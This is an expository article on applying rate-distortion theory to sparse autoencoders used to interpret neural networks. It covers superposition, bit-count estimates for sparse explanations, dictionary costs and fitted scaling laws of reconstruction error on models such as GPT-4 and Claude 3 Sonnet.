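# Rate-distortion limits on sparse explanations of neural networks

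## What is compressed and how the loss is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger one as a short sum of learned parts. Researchers hope people can name each part. The sum almost always leaves out some of the original state. Larger SAEs leave out less, but with diminishing returns.

Claude Shannon founded rate-distortion theory to work out how many bits a description needs if it may contain a given amount of error. Engineers use it to compress sound, images and video. Applying it to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) means treating an explanation of a network as a compressed copy of the network's state.

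### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of d numbers, called an activation, which encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that researchers often use for tests, d is 768, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

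The obvious way to read an activation is one number, or neuron, at a time. In language models this mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and call one that stands for a single concept monosemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that the concepts are present but lie along directions that need not line up with the neurons. An activation x is then a weighted sum:

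x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Here a feature is a property of the input, such as "this is French", wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token. Most of the fᵢ are zero on most tokens.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B are clear counterexamples to the strong form, since both arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak form, but it is hard to refute because a result about one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or models. An SAE can use only directions, so it has to combine several of them to represent a circle.

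A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model with d = 768 presumably needs to represent far more than 768 concepts. It can do so if the directions overlap slightly, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that a reading taken along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active.

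Whether storing more features than there are dimensions is worth the interference depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

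*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is wrong only when both features are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If p is 1%, this decoder misses about 1% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder misses half of it, however small p is.

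An activation can hold features that a simple decoder cannot recover. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quantifies this gap. Suppose that at most k of m features are active at once. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, a width d of order k·log(m/k) is enough to recover them exactly. If a linear probe has to read each feature to within a fixed error, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and order k²·log m is enough. In both cases the number of features can be exponential in d, but far fewer can be active at once if a linear probe has to read them. For features that are either on or off, the lower bound still holds when a bias and a nonlinear function follow the probe. An SAE's encoder has much the same form, so an activation may well hold features that the encoder cannot recover cleanly.

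### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into n numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each of the n units, called a latent, has a strength zᵢ that varies from token to token and a fixed direction, given by one column of the matrix W_dec. The directions together form the dictionary, and n is the dictionary width. The function σ sets nearly all the strengths to zero, and the number that remain active on a token is the sparsity level, k or L0. Training the SAE requires no concept labels and adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping k low.

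The decoder's sum has the same form as the sum that defines superposition, which is the method's whole appeal. Ideally, the columns of W_dec match the directions wᵢ that the network uses, but low error does not guarantee this. The width of an SAE is also not a count of the network's features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were ever in use. Shi and colleagues caution that such figures describe the dictionary someone chose to fit, and many of its latents probably overlap.

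The main variants differ in the choice of σ:

- **ReLU** sets negative values to zero, and training adds a penalty on the total strength so that more of them end up there.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU** sets a value to zero if it falls below a threshold, learned separately for each latent, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU function to SAEs, where it is still widely used. For example, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

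### A reconstruction by hand

Take activations of just two numbers, and a dictionary of four latents that point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The encoder scores each latent by multiplying its direction into the activation, and TopK with k = 1 keeps the highest score. For the activation (4, 1) the scores are 4, −4, 1 and −1. The right-pointing latent stays on with strength 4, the decoder returns 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 0), and the squared error is 0² + 1² = 1. Four tokens give the following:

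| Activation | Latent kept | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | right, 4 | (4, 0) | 1 | 17 |
| (−4, −1) | left, 4 | (−4, 0) | 1 | 17 |
| (1, −3) | down, 3 | (0, −3) | 1 | 10 |
| (−1, 3) | up, 3 | (0, 3) | 1 | 10 |
| Total | | | 4 | 54 |

A raw squared error of 4 is hard to interpret without a scale. The usual solution, which Gao and colleagues also adopt, is to divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation, here (0, 0). The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which here is 4/54, or about 0.074. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one with the same error as the baseline has an FVU of 1.

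The example also shows why σ matters. A plain ReLU would keep both positive scores for (4, 1) and reconstruct it exactly, but with two active latents. Lowering every score by 2 makes the ReLU sparse again, but the surviving latent then has strength 2 instead of 4, and the squared error rises to 5. A JumpReLU with its threshold at 2 removes the small score and leaves the large one unchanged, so the error is back to 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed their variant to avoid this underestimate.

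With k still at 1, adding a fifth latent along (4, 1) to the dictionary captures that activation exactly and lowers the FVU to 3/54, about 0.056. Three more latents, one for each remaining activation, bring it to zero. By then the dictionary is a lookup table and explains nothing about how the activations are made up. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no interesting structure. Anyone who claims that some error is impossible to remove therefore has to state what is held fixed, whether that is the width, the number of active latents or the number of bits.

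### Lossy compression

In lossy compression, a sender describes a signal X using R bits, where R is the rate, and a receiver turns the bits into a reconstruction X̂. The two agree beforehand on a codebook, a list of 2^R possible reconstructions, so the message is just the index of one entry. A distortion measure assigns a penalty to each mismatch between signal and reconstruction, and D is the average penalty.

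Squared error is the common measure of distortion, largely because it is simple, but it can mislead. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, give the example of a speech recording shifted slightly in time, which has a large squared error but sounds the same. Squared error can also mislead for activations, because it counts an error along a direction that has no effect on later layers the same as an equally large error along a direction they depend on. Researchers therefore also measure distortion by feeding x̂ to the rest of the model in place of x and recording how much the output changes.

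The rate-distortion function gives the smallest rate that can meet a given error:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X; X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ from X whose average distortion is at most D

I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the reconstruction reveals about the signal. It is zero when the two are independent. The central theorem of rate-distortion theory is that no code with a rate below this minimum, R(D), can bring the average error down to D, but codes that describe long runs of samples together can do so at rates as close to R(D) as one likes.

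For a Gaussian (bell-curve) signal with variance σ² and squared error, the answer is short: R(D) = ½·log₂(σ²/D) for any D up to σ². Turned round, it gives the least error for a budget of R bits per dimension:

D = σ²·2^(−2R)

| Bits per dimension | Least possible error | Removed by the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | – |
| 1 | σ²/4 | 0.75σ² |
| 2 | σ²/16 | 0.1875σ² |

*Strongly Typical Sequences and Rate Distortion 2* (Weissman, 2018) explains the formula geometrically. N samples of the signal can be treated as one point in N dimensions. Such points lie approximately within a ball of radius √(Nσ²), and each codebook entry can represent every point within √(ND) of it. Covering the large ball takes at least (σ²/D)^(N/2) balls of radius √(ND). The base-2 logarithm of that number, divided by N, is ½·log₂(σ²/D) bits per sample.

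Approaching the limit requires coding many samples together. A sender with one bit for a single sample does best by sending its sign. The receiver then guesses about +0.80σ or −0.80σ, for an error of 0.363σ², compared with 0.25σ² at the limit.

Real signals have strong and weak components, and the best code gives more bits to the strong ones. Take three independent Gaussian components with variances 16, 4 and 0.5, and a total of three bits. The method that Cover and Thomas call reverse water-filling gives two bits to the first, one to the second and none to the third. The errors are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the FVU is 2.5/20.5, or about 0.12. The weakest component is missing from the reconstruction, and it receives bits only when the total exceeds four.

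In the Gaussian case, each bit removes three quarters of the remaining error, so each successive bit reduces the error by less. The reduction per bit cannot grow for any other signal either, because Cover and Thomas prove that R(D) is always convex. Diminishing returns per bit are therefore expected, and on their own they are poor evidence of a barrier, since the Gaussian error also shows them and still gets arbitrarily close to zero with enough bits.

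### The sparse code as a message

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) apply the scheme to interpretability in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. The sender and receiver share a trained SAE. For each activation, the sender transmits only the sparse code z, which the receiver decodes. The sparse code is the message, the dictionary is the shared codebook, and the reconstruction error is the distortion. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) also count the decoder as part of the message, but the sender transmits it only once and sends a code for every activation, so the decoder's share becomes negligible over enough text.

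Mencattini and colleagues use the average number of active latents, k, as a substitute for the rate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the total strength of the latents. It also treats the network layer itself as a lossy code whose width limits what it can carry, so an SAE compresses something already compressed. Neither substitute for the rate is measured in bits. Naming one latent out of a thousand takes about 10 bits and naming one out of 16 million takes about 24, but either adds one to k. Widening the dictionary while keeping k fixed therefore makes the message longer.

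R(D) allows any decoder and any block length, while an SAE encodes one token at a time and its decoder can only add up directions. No SAE can achieve distortion D at a rate below R(D), and a real one may need a much higher rate. The Gaussian formula also doesn't give the bound for activations, whose distribution isn't known exactly. Gaussian signals are the hardest to compress for a given variance, so an ideal code for activations could reach the same distortion at a lower rate than the formula gives.

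Gao and colleagues were not sure at first whether the curves they fitted to their SAEs' error should include a constant term. Adding one improved the fits substantially, which suggests that some of the error does not shrink as the SAE gets wider. Do rate-distortion limits explain why each increase in dictionary size reduces the error by less, and is there some error that no increase can remove?

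## How many bits a sparse explanation uses

Since k is only a proxy for the rate, an explanation's size in bits has to be counted directly. The total includes the bits needed to specify which latents are active and how strong each one is, plus the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which are counted only once.

### Latents and strengths

Suppose a dictionary has n latents and exactly k of them are active on a token. The number of possible sets is "n choose k", so at most log₂(n choose k) bits identify the right one. A simpler method lists the active latents one at a time, at log₂ n bits each. If each strength takes B more bits, the message comes to

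bits per token ≈ k(B + log₂ n)

Ayonrinde and colleagues use this estimate as an upper bound. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same count to a real sender and receiver, two AI agents that exchange internal states. Its dictionary has 4,096 latents, so each index takes 12 bits.

The estimate is somewhat high, because a list also transmits an order, and the order of the latents means nothing. With n = 25,000 and k = 65, the list takes 950 bits and the unordered set only 648. Some latents are also more common than others, and a good code gives common ones shorter names. If a latent is active on a fraction p of tokens, the average cost of reporting whether it is on is the entropy

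H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

For a latent that is active on 1% of tokens, this is 0.08 bits per token.

B depends on how coarsely one can round the strengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues round more and more coarsely until the error rises more than they will accept. Leaving B out would be a mistake because a number with unlimited digits can hold any amount of information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that even in a sparse network, a single weight could in principle store an entire corpus.

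Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried B = 0, with latents that are either on or off, because they worried that exact strengths could hide information that nobody can interpret. Most of their tests used transcoders, which have the same form as SAEs but predict a model component's output from its input. Using on/off latents increased the error. Automatically written labels fitted these latents better on average, but not when more frequent latents were given more weight. Some on/off latents were active on over half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. If so, some of the bits saved on strengths are still needed elsewhere in the explanation.

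### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of sending an activation from GPT-2 small. They allow 7 bits per number, which is 8-bit precision without the sign bit, because the strengths in an SAE are never negative.

| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible input | see below | 13,993 |

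The last published figure doesn't follow from the formula. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAE was trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so the dictionary would need 50,257¹²⁸ latents. Naming one of them takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits, and its strength takes another 7, for a total of 2,006. The published figure is 7 times 1,999. The SAE has the shortest message with either figure.

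The comparison is uneven, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because only the SAE is lossy. It explains 93% of the variance, while the other two codes reproduce the activation in full. Encoding the raw activation with the same 7% loss could also take fewer bits.

A fairer test compares the SAE with another lossy method. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Each method gets 64 coefficients, leaving aside the first principal component. On GPT-2, the FVU is 0.54 for PCA with the same 64 directions for every token, 0.36 for PCA with the 64 largest coefficients for each token, and 0.14 for the SAE. The SAE does clearly better, but the methods use different numbers of bits. PCA with fixed directions needs no indices, while an SAE with 25,000 latents needs about 640 bits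 to specify which 64 are active. Those bits could encode another 80 principal components at 8 bits each, so the SAE's lead would be smaller if both methods used the same number of bits.

### Why the sparsest code is not the best

Minimising k alone leads back to the lookup table, which has one latent for each activation and makes no error but explains nothing. Counting bits rules out the table in the GPT-2 example only because that table covers every possible text, which makes its message 2,006 bits long. A table for a real corpus of a billion tokens has a billion entries, and an index into it takes about 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE's message.

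This table's size rules it out. It holds one 5,376-bit entry per token, so sending it takes as many bits as sending all the raw activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the calculation, which is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed width but not for a lookup table, which grows with the data.

They looked for the best point between these extremes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with many combinations of width and k, kept those with about the same squared error, rounded the strengths to roughly 5 bits and added up the entropies. Narrow dictionaries needed many active latents, so most of the bits encoded strengths, and the latents looked like dots or small fragments. Very wide dictionaries needed few active latents but used many bits to identify them, and their latents looked like whole digits, close to copies of the training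 images. Dictionaries of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

This is a good sign for the method, but the images are simple and the description of the latents is based on a sample of them. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a range of SAEs for each level of error.

### When splitting a feature costs bits

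As dictionaries get wider, latents tend to split into narrower versions of themselves. For instance, researchers have found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Some splits reveal a real distinction, but others use extra latents without revealing one.

Ayonrinde and colleagues study the simplest case, two features A and B that are each on or off. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B. The other has three latents: A alone, B alone, and both together. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the three-latent one always has fewer active latents on average, since it needs only one when A and B occur together. Suppose that A and B are each on for 10% of tokens:

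| How often both are on | Dictionary | Average k | Bits, coding each latent separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of tokens (independent) | three latents | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens (often together) | two latents | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of tokens (often together) | three latents | 0.12 | 0.685 |

Splitting makes the message longer when the features are independent and shorter when they usually occur together. Because splitting lowers k, training an SAE only for low error and low k encourages it in both cases.

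The two dictionaries carry the same information, so a joint code for all the latents would be equally long for both, at 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.680 bits in the other. The differences in the table arise only because each latent has its own code, which wastes bits whenever the state of one latent helps to predict the state of another.

### Independent additivity

Ayonrinde and colleagues insist on separate codes because people need to read latents separately. They call this requirement independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their individual explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 latents contains 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to learn what each one means.

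The requirement rules out most nonlinear decoders. They might compress activations further, but the effect of one latent would depend on which others were active. The requirement also rules out joint codes like the one in the splitting example, even though they are shorter.

Trees of latents are still allowed. Suppose half of all tokens concern animals, and half of those concern birds. An ordinary SAE might learn "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together. Average k is 0.5 and the message takes 1.62 bits. A tree has a latent for "animal", and the message includes a second latent for "bird" only when "animal" is active. Average k rises to 0.75, but the message takes 1.5 bits. A reader can understand each tree without looking at the others, so the saving doesn't make the explanation harder to read.

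Ayonrinde and colleagues say that linear decoders automatically satisfy independent additivity, which seems too strong. A linear decoder adds vectors, but that doesn't guarantee that their meanings add up. Raw neurons also add up as vectors, and most people find them unreadable. Latents labelled "negation" and "praise" might reconstruct an activation perfectly, and a reader who simply combined the labels could still misunderstand the sentence. You also can't tell from the number of bits whether each latent stands for one concept, which is why Mencattini and colleagues treat polysemanticity as a third quantity beside rate and distortion.

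### Is the L1 penalty an information rate?

The penalty in a ReLU SAE is on the total strength of its latents, or L1 norm. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses this norm as the rate in the second of two nested compression problems. First, the network layer compresses the input X into an activation H:

R_network(D) = the minimum of I(X; H), with an average loss on the network's task of at most D

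Then the SAE compresses the activation into a sparse code z:

R_SAE(D) = the minimum average of |z₁| + … + |zₙ|, with an average squared error of at most D

The two problems measure distortion differently. The layer can discard anything its task doesn't need without increasing its distortion, while the SAE's squared error doesn't depend on the task.

They also measure the rate differently, and only the first rate is in bits. Doubling the length of every dictionary direction and halving every strength halves the L1 norm without changing the reconstruction or the information. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, note that preventing this requires a limit on the length of the directions. The SAEs in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* use the same weights for encoding and decoding, which also fixes the scale. Even then, a latent with a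 strength of 5 on every token adds 5 to the norm but gives the receiver no information.

The L1 norm matches a code length, up to constants, in one special case, when strengths follow an exponential distribution with a fixed scale. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for a value with probability P, and under this distribution that length grows linearly with the strength. The total length is then the L1 norm times a constant, plus another constant. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets its L1 term as the code length of the coefficients. But an exponential distribution almost never produces an exact zero, while an SAE's latents are zero on most tokens. The L1 norm therefore leaves out the bits needed to specify which latents are active, which are the larger part of the message in the GPT-2 example. For this reason, it is better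 treated as a convenient training penalty than as an information rate.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* also computes an entropy, but of the latents' shares of total strength over many tokens. It then raises e to that entropy, measured in natural units, to get a number of "effective features". In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, but there were only 5,600 effective features because many latents were rarely active. The number of effective features measures how evenly the strength is spread, not the length of a message. For example, two latents that are always on at the same constant strength count as two effective features but carry no information.

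The count can also depend on the training penalty. In a test on a network with 64 hidden neurons, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, but only when the L1 penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, which the paper attributes to feature splitting.

### When the dictionary should count

The minimum description length principle favours the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the model and the data given the model. Ramírez and Sapiro applied it to learned dictionaries by counting the bits for the dictionary, the coefficients and the remaining error. Mencattini and colleagues leave out the dictionary, which makes sense for someone using a finished SAE but can mislead someone choosing between SAEs of different widths.

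How much it misleads depends on the number of tokens, N, that share the dictionary. More tokens determine each entry more precisely, so each free number in the dictionary needs about ½·log₂ N bits. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use this cost and divide it by N. For an ordinary SAE, where each direction has d − 1 free numbers, the dictionary adds n(d − 1)·log₂ N / 2N bits per token. With d = 768:

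| Dictionary width | Shared by a million tokens | Shared by a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 191 bits per token | 0.3 bits per token |
| 16 million | about 122,000 bits per token | 183 bits per token |

For the smaller dictionary, a large corpus makes the cost negligible. For the larger one it remains noticeable even over a billion tokens.

Two other approaches avoid counting the dictionary's numbers directly. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* adds a training penalty for each dictionary direction that is used at all. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes prequential coding, in which the sender and receiver train the same model on the data sent so far and use it to code the next piece, so the model itself is never transmitted. Learning the model instead takes extra bits in the early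 messages, which are longer because the model is still poor.

Bits per token don't measure human effort well. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines the conciseness of an SAE explanation as the number of bits needed to describe the latents, even when the final explanation is in words. But someone reading about one token reads k labels, whether the dictionary has a thousand latents or a million, so k is probably a better measure of that person's effort. Whoever prepares the dictionary has to label and check all n latents. At ten words per label, 25,000 latents need 250,000 words and 16 million need 160 million. Anyone who claims that one explanation is simpler than another should therefore specify whose work it reduces.

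### Comparing dictionaries at the same error

The cleanest way to compare lossy codes is to make them all reach the same error. Fel and colleagues do this by also charging for the bits needed to correct whatever the dictionary leaves out:

total = which latents are active + their strengths + the correction + a share of the dictionary

They applied it to DINOv3, a vision model. To choose an acceptable error, they rounded the model's activations more and more coarsely and checked how well simple classifiers could still use them. Image classification and segmentation barely suffered up to an FVU of about 0.2, but depth estimation required about 0.1.

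They then compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries that switch directions on in blocks. Blocks save bits because one index covers several directions. Choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks with three directions each takes 148 bits, while choosing the same number of directions individually, 48 of 12,288, takes 449. At an FVU of 0.2, the version with perpendicular directions inside each block used fewer bits than ordinary SAEs at every width and sparsity level tested, and did best with two to four directions per block. Another version did best with one to three. Fel and colleagues warn that the number of bits changes little near the best block size, so they trust the general trend more than any exact size. The totals are estimates because the bits for strengths and corrections were calculated with Gaussian formulas, not measured from a compressed file.

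### What doubling the width costs

With k fixed, each doubling of the width adds about one bit per active latent. In the GPT-2 example that is 65 bits, or less than 5% of the message, if enough tokens share the dictionary. An ideal code for a Gaussian signal in 768 dimensions could use 65 extra bits to reduce its squared error by at least 11%, however the variance is spread across the dimensions. If doubling an SAE's width reduces its squared error by less than 11%, the SAE uses the extra bits less efficiently than that ideal code.

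## How reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow

Since 2024, researchers have trained series of SAEs that differ mainly in width and fitted curves to their errors. With the number of active latents k held fixed, the curve usually has this form:

error = A·n^(−a) + B

The first term is the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary widens, and a, the width exponent, sets how quickly it shrinks. With a = 0.16, for example, each doubling of n removes about 11% of that part. The constant B is the apparent floor. If B is positive, no width brings the error below it, whereas if B is zero, the error still approaches zero, with diminishing returns. The two cases can look almost the same over the widths trained so far.

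### The GPT-4 measurements

Gao and colleagues made the measurement that most later researchers compare their results with. They took activations from one layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, as it processed 64-token passages. They scaled every activation to the same length, so that no token counted more than another, and trained TopK SAEs on them. To compare widths, they trained each SAE until it had nearly stopped improving, which shows the best reconstruction their training method can reach with unlimited compute. The number of tokens needed to reach this point grew with width, roughly as n^0.65.

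They say they don't fully understand why their curves fit better with a constant term. They guess that activations mix components with more and less structure, and that the error from the least structured ones, perhaps plain noise, hardly falls as the dictionary grows.

Their law for width and sparsity together is

L(n,k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the FVU. The first exponential is the removable part and the second is the floor. Collecting the terms in ln n gives a width exponent of 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, which is 0.13 at k = 16, 0.16 at k = 32 and 0.22 at k = 128. Widening therefore helps more when more latents are active. The floor falls much more slowly, from 0.21 to 0.20 to 0.18 at the same three sparsity levels.

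The law holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions, d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the trends began to bend at about k = 256, and at k = 512 the error depended much less on the width. With so many latents per token, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning a few hundred general directions and using them for nearly every token, much as PCA does.

Two other results from the same work suggest that these six numbers depend on the model and the training method. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same error at the same k, and their width exponents were worse. On GPT-2 small, the error of TopK SAEs fell more steeply with width than that of ReLU SAEs trained on the same activations. If the exponent depends partly on the method, the floor may too.

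### The law in numbers

What follows is arithmetic on the fitted law, not a set of measurements. At k = 32 it gives:

| Dictionary width | Removable part | Apparent floor | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 (2^17) | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 1 million (2^20) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 16.8 million (2^24) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 340 billion | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.219 |

Even the third row is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that width on 40 billion tokens, but they lacked the compute to train it to convergence and could not include it in a consistent series with the others.

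At 16.8 million latents, doubling the dictionary again would remove 10.7% of the removable error, or about 0.011. The floor makes up two thirds of the total error, so the total would fall by only 3.6%, about a third of the percentage reduction that the power law alone would give.

The last row gives the width at which the removable part shrinks to a tenth of the floor. At 340 billion latents, it is about 20,000 times as wide as the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained. If the number of training tokens kept growing as n^0.65, training would take over 600 times as many tokens and, since compute scales with the product of latents and tokens, about 13 million times as much compute. Gao and colleagues point out that their token rule must fail at some width, because each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal. Fitted power laws for neural networks also often bend outside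 the range they were fitted on. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) describes several such cases, including image models whose performance levels off at extreme amounts of compute. The 340 billion figure therefore illustrates how little widening would achieve if the law continued to hold, and is not a forecast.

Activating more latents lowers the floor even less. Halving the floor would take 2^(1/0.085), or about 3,500, times as many active latents, which is over 110,000 per token starting from k = 32. An explanation that long isn't sparse, and the law would have stopped applying long before then, because to reconstruct an activation exactly, an SAE needs only about as many active latents as the activation has dimensions.

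The total error, though, still depends strongly on k. At 16.8 million latents, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the fitted FVU from 0.30 to 0.23, slightly more than the reduction from widening the dictionary 16 times, from 1 million latents, at k = 32. But with 7 bits per strength, the 96 extra active latents add about 3,000 bits to each token's message, while the wider dictionary adds 4 bits to each of 32 indices, or 128 bits. As long as enough tokens share the dictionary, each bit added by widening it removes about 20 times as much error as a bit added by raising k. Width has diminishing returns per latent, but including rarely active latents in the codebook adds few bits per token.

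### Measurements on other models

Anthropic studied the same question at about the same time, with a different measure of success. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024) varied the number of latents and the length of training for SAEs on a small four-layer model and tracked the training loss, which is the squared error plus five times the L1 norm of the latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for the best combination of width and training time for each compute budget. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

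This agrees with the GPT-4 results about diminishing returns but is little evidence for or against a floor, because the loss combines error with sparsity and k was free to change along the curve. Anthropic reports cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but reduced k by 30%. The published summary of the three large SAEs, which have 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, gives only bounds. All three had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU was 0.35 or less, but the summary doesn't show how error changed with dictionary size.

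The small models are easier to reconstruct than GPT-4. With 131,072 latents, an SAE on the residual stream (the activations passed from layer to layer) of a four-layer model had a normalised error of 0.25 with 9 active latents, 0.16 with 33 and 0.095 with 82. At the same width and with 32 active latents, the GPT-4 law gives 0.42. The comparison is rough because the SAEs differ in type and training, but it fits the finding that larger models need wider dictionaries.

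In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to compare documents, rather than on activations. The embeddings came from about 420,000 abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. Reconstruction error followed a power law with no constant term, and the width exponent rose from 0.12 to 0.18 as k increased, much like the exponents for GPT-4.

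The missing constant doesn't rule out a floor, because the widths ran only from two to nine times the 1,536 dimensions of the embeddings, a range too narrow to reveal one. The GPT-4 law at k = 32 has a floor of 0.20, but between those same widths its total error is within about 0.2% of a pure power law with an exponent of 0.10. Someone who fitted a pure power law over that range would miss the floor and underestimate the true exponent of 0.16.

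For the embeddings, doubling the dictionary at k = 16 adds 16 bits to the message and removes about 8% of the error. With 16 more bits, an ideal code for a Gaussian signal in 1,536 dimensions is guaranteed to remove at least 1.4% of its error. The ideal code would start from a much lower error at the same rate, so these SAEs have more left to gain from each bit.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, studied diminishing returns within a single dictionary. They trained SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and ranked the latents in each by their average squared strength. In the middle of the ranking, average squared strength fell roughly as a power of the rank, with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27. Activation frequency followed a similar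 pattern, with exponents between 1.00 and 1.20.

A ranking like this is enough to produce diminishing returns. If the contributions added up, the total from latents beyond rank n would shrink as n to the power −0.03 to −0.27, a range that includes the width exponents for GPT-4. This assumption is crude because latents overlap and a narrower SAE trained from scratch would learn different ones. The power laws also fit only moderately well (R² between 0.74 and 0.89), and the contributions of the least important latents fell faster than the fitted curves. Training on only 50 million tokens may have contributed, since rare latents would have had few examples to learn from.

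Peter and Søgaard then kept only the highest-ranked latents, reduced k in proportion, and measured how the error grew. Ordinary SAEs pruned this way had higher error at every size than Matryoshka SAEs, which train a small dictionary nested within larger ones. The pruned SAEs were easier to interpret, though. How error changes with dictionary size therefore depends on what the dictionary was trained for.

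### Whether usefulness also levels off

Reconstruction error is only a stand-in for what people want from an SAE. Anthropic warns that the link between the loss and the usefulness of the latents is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale. The error could therefore level off while the latents kept getting more useful, or keep falling after they stopped.

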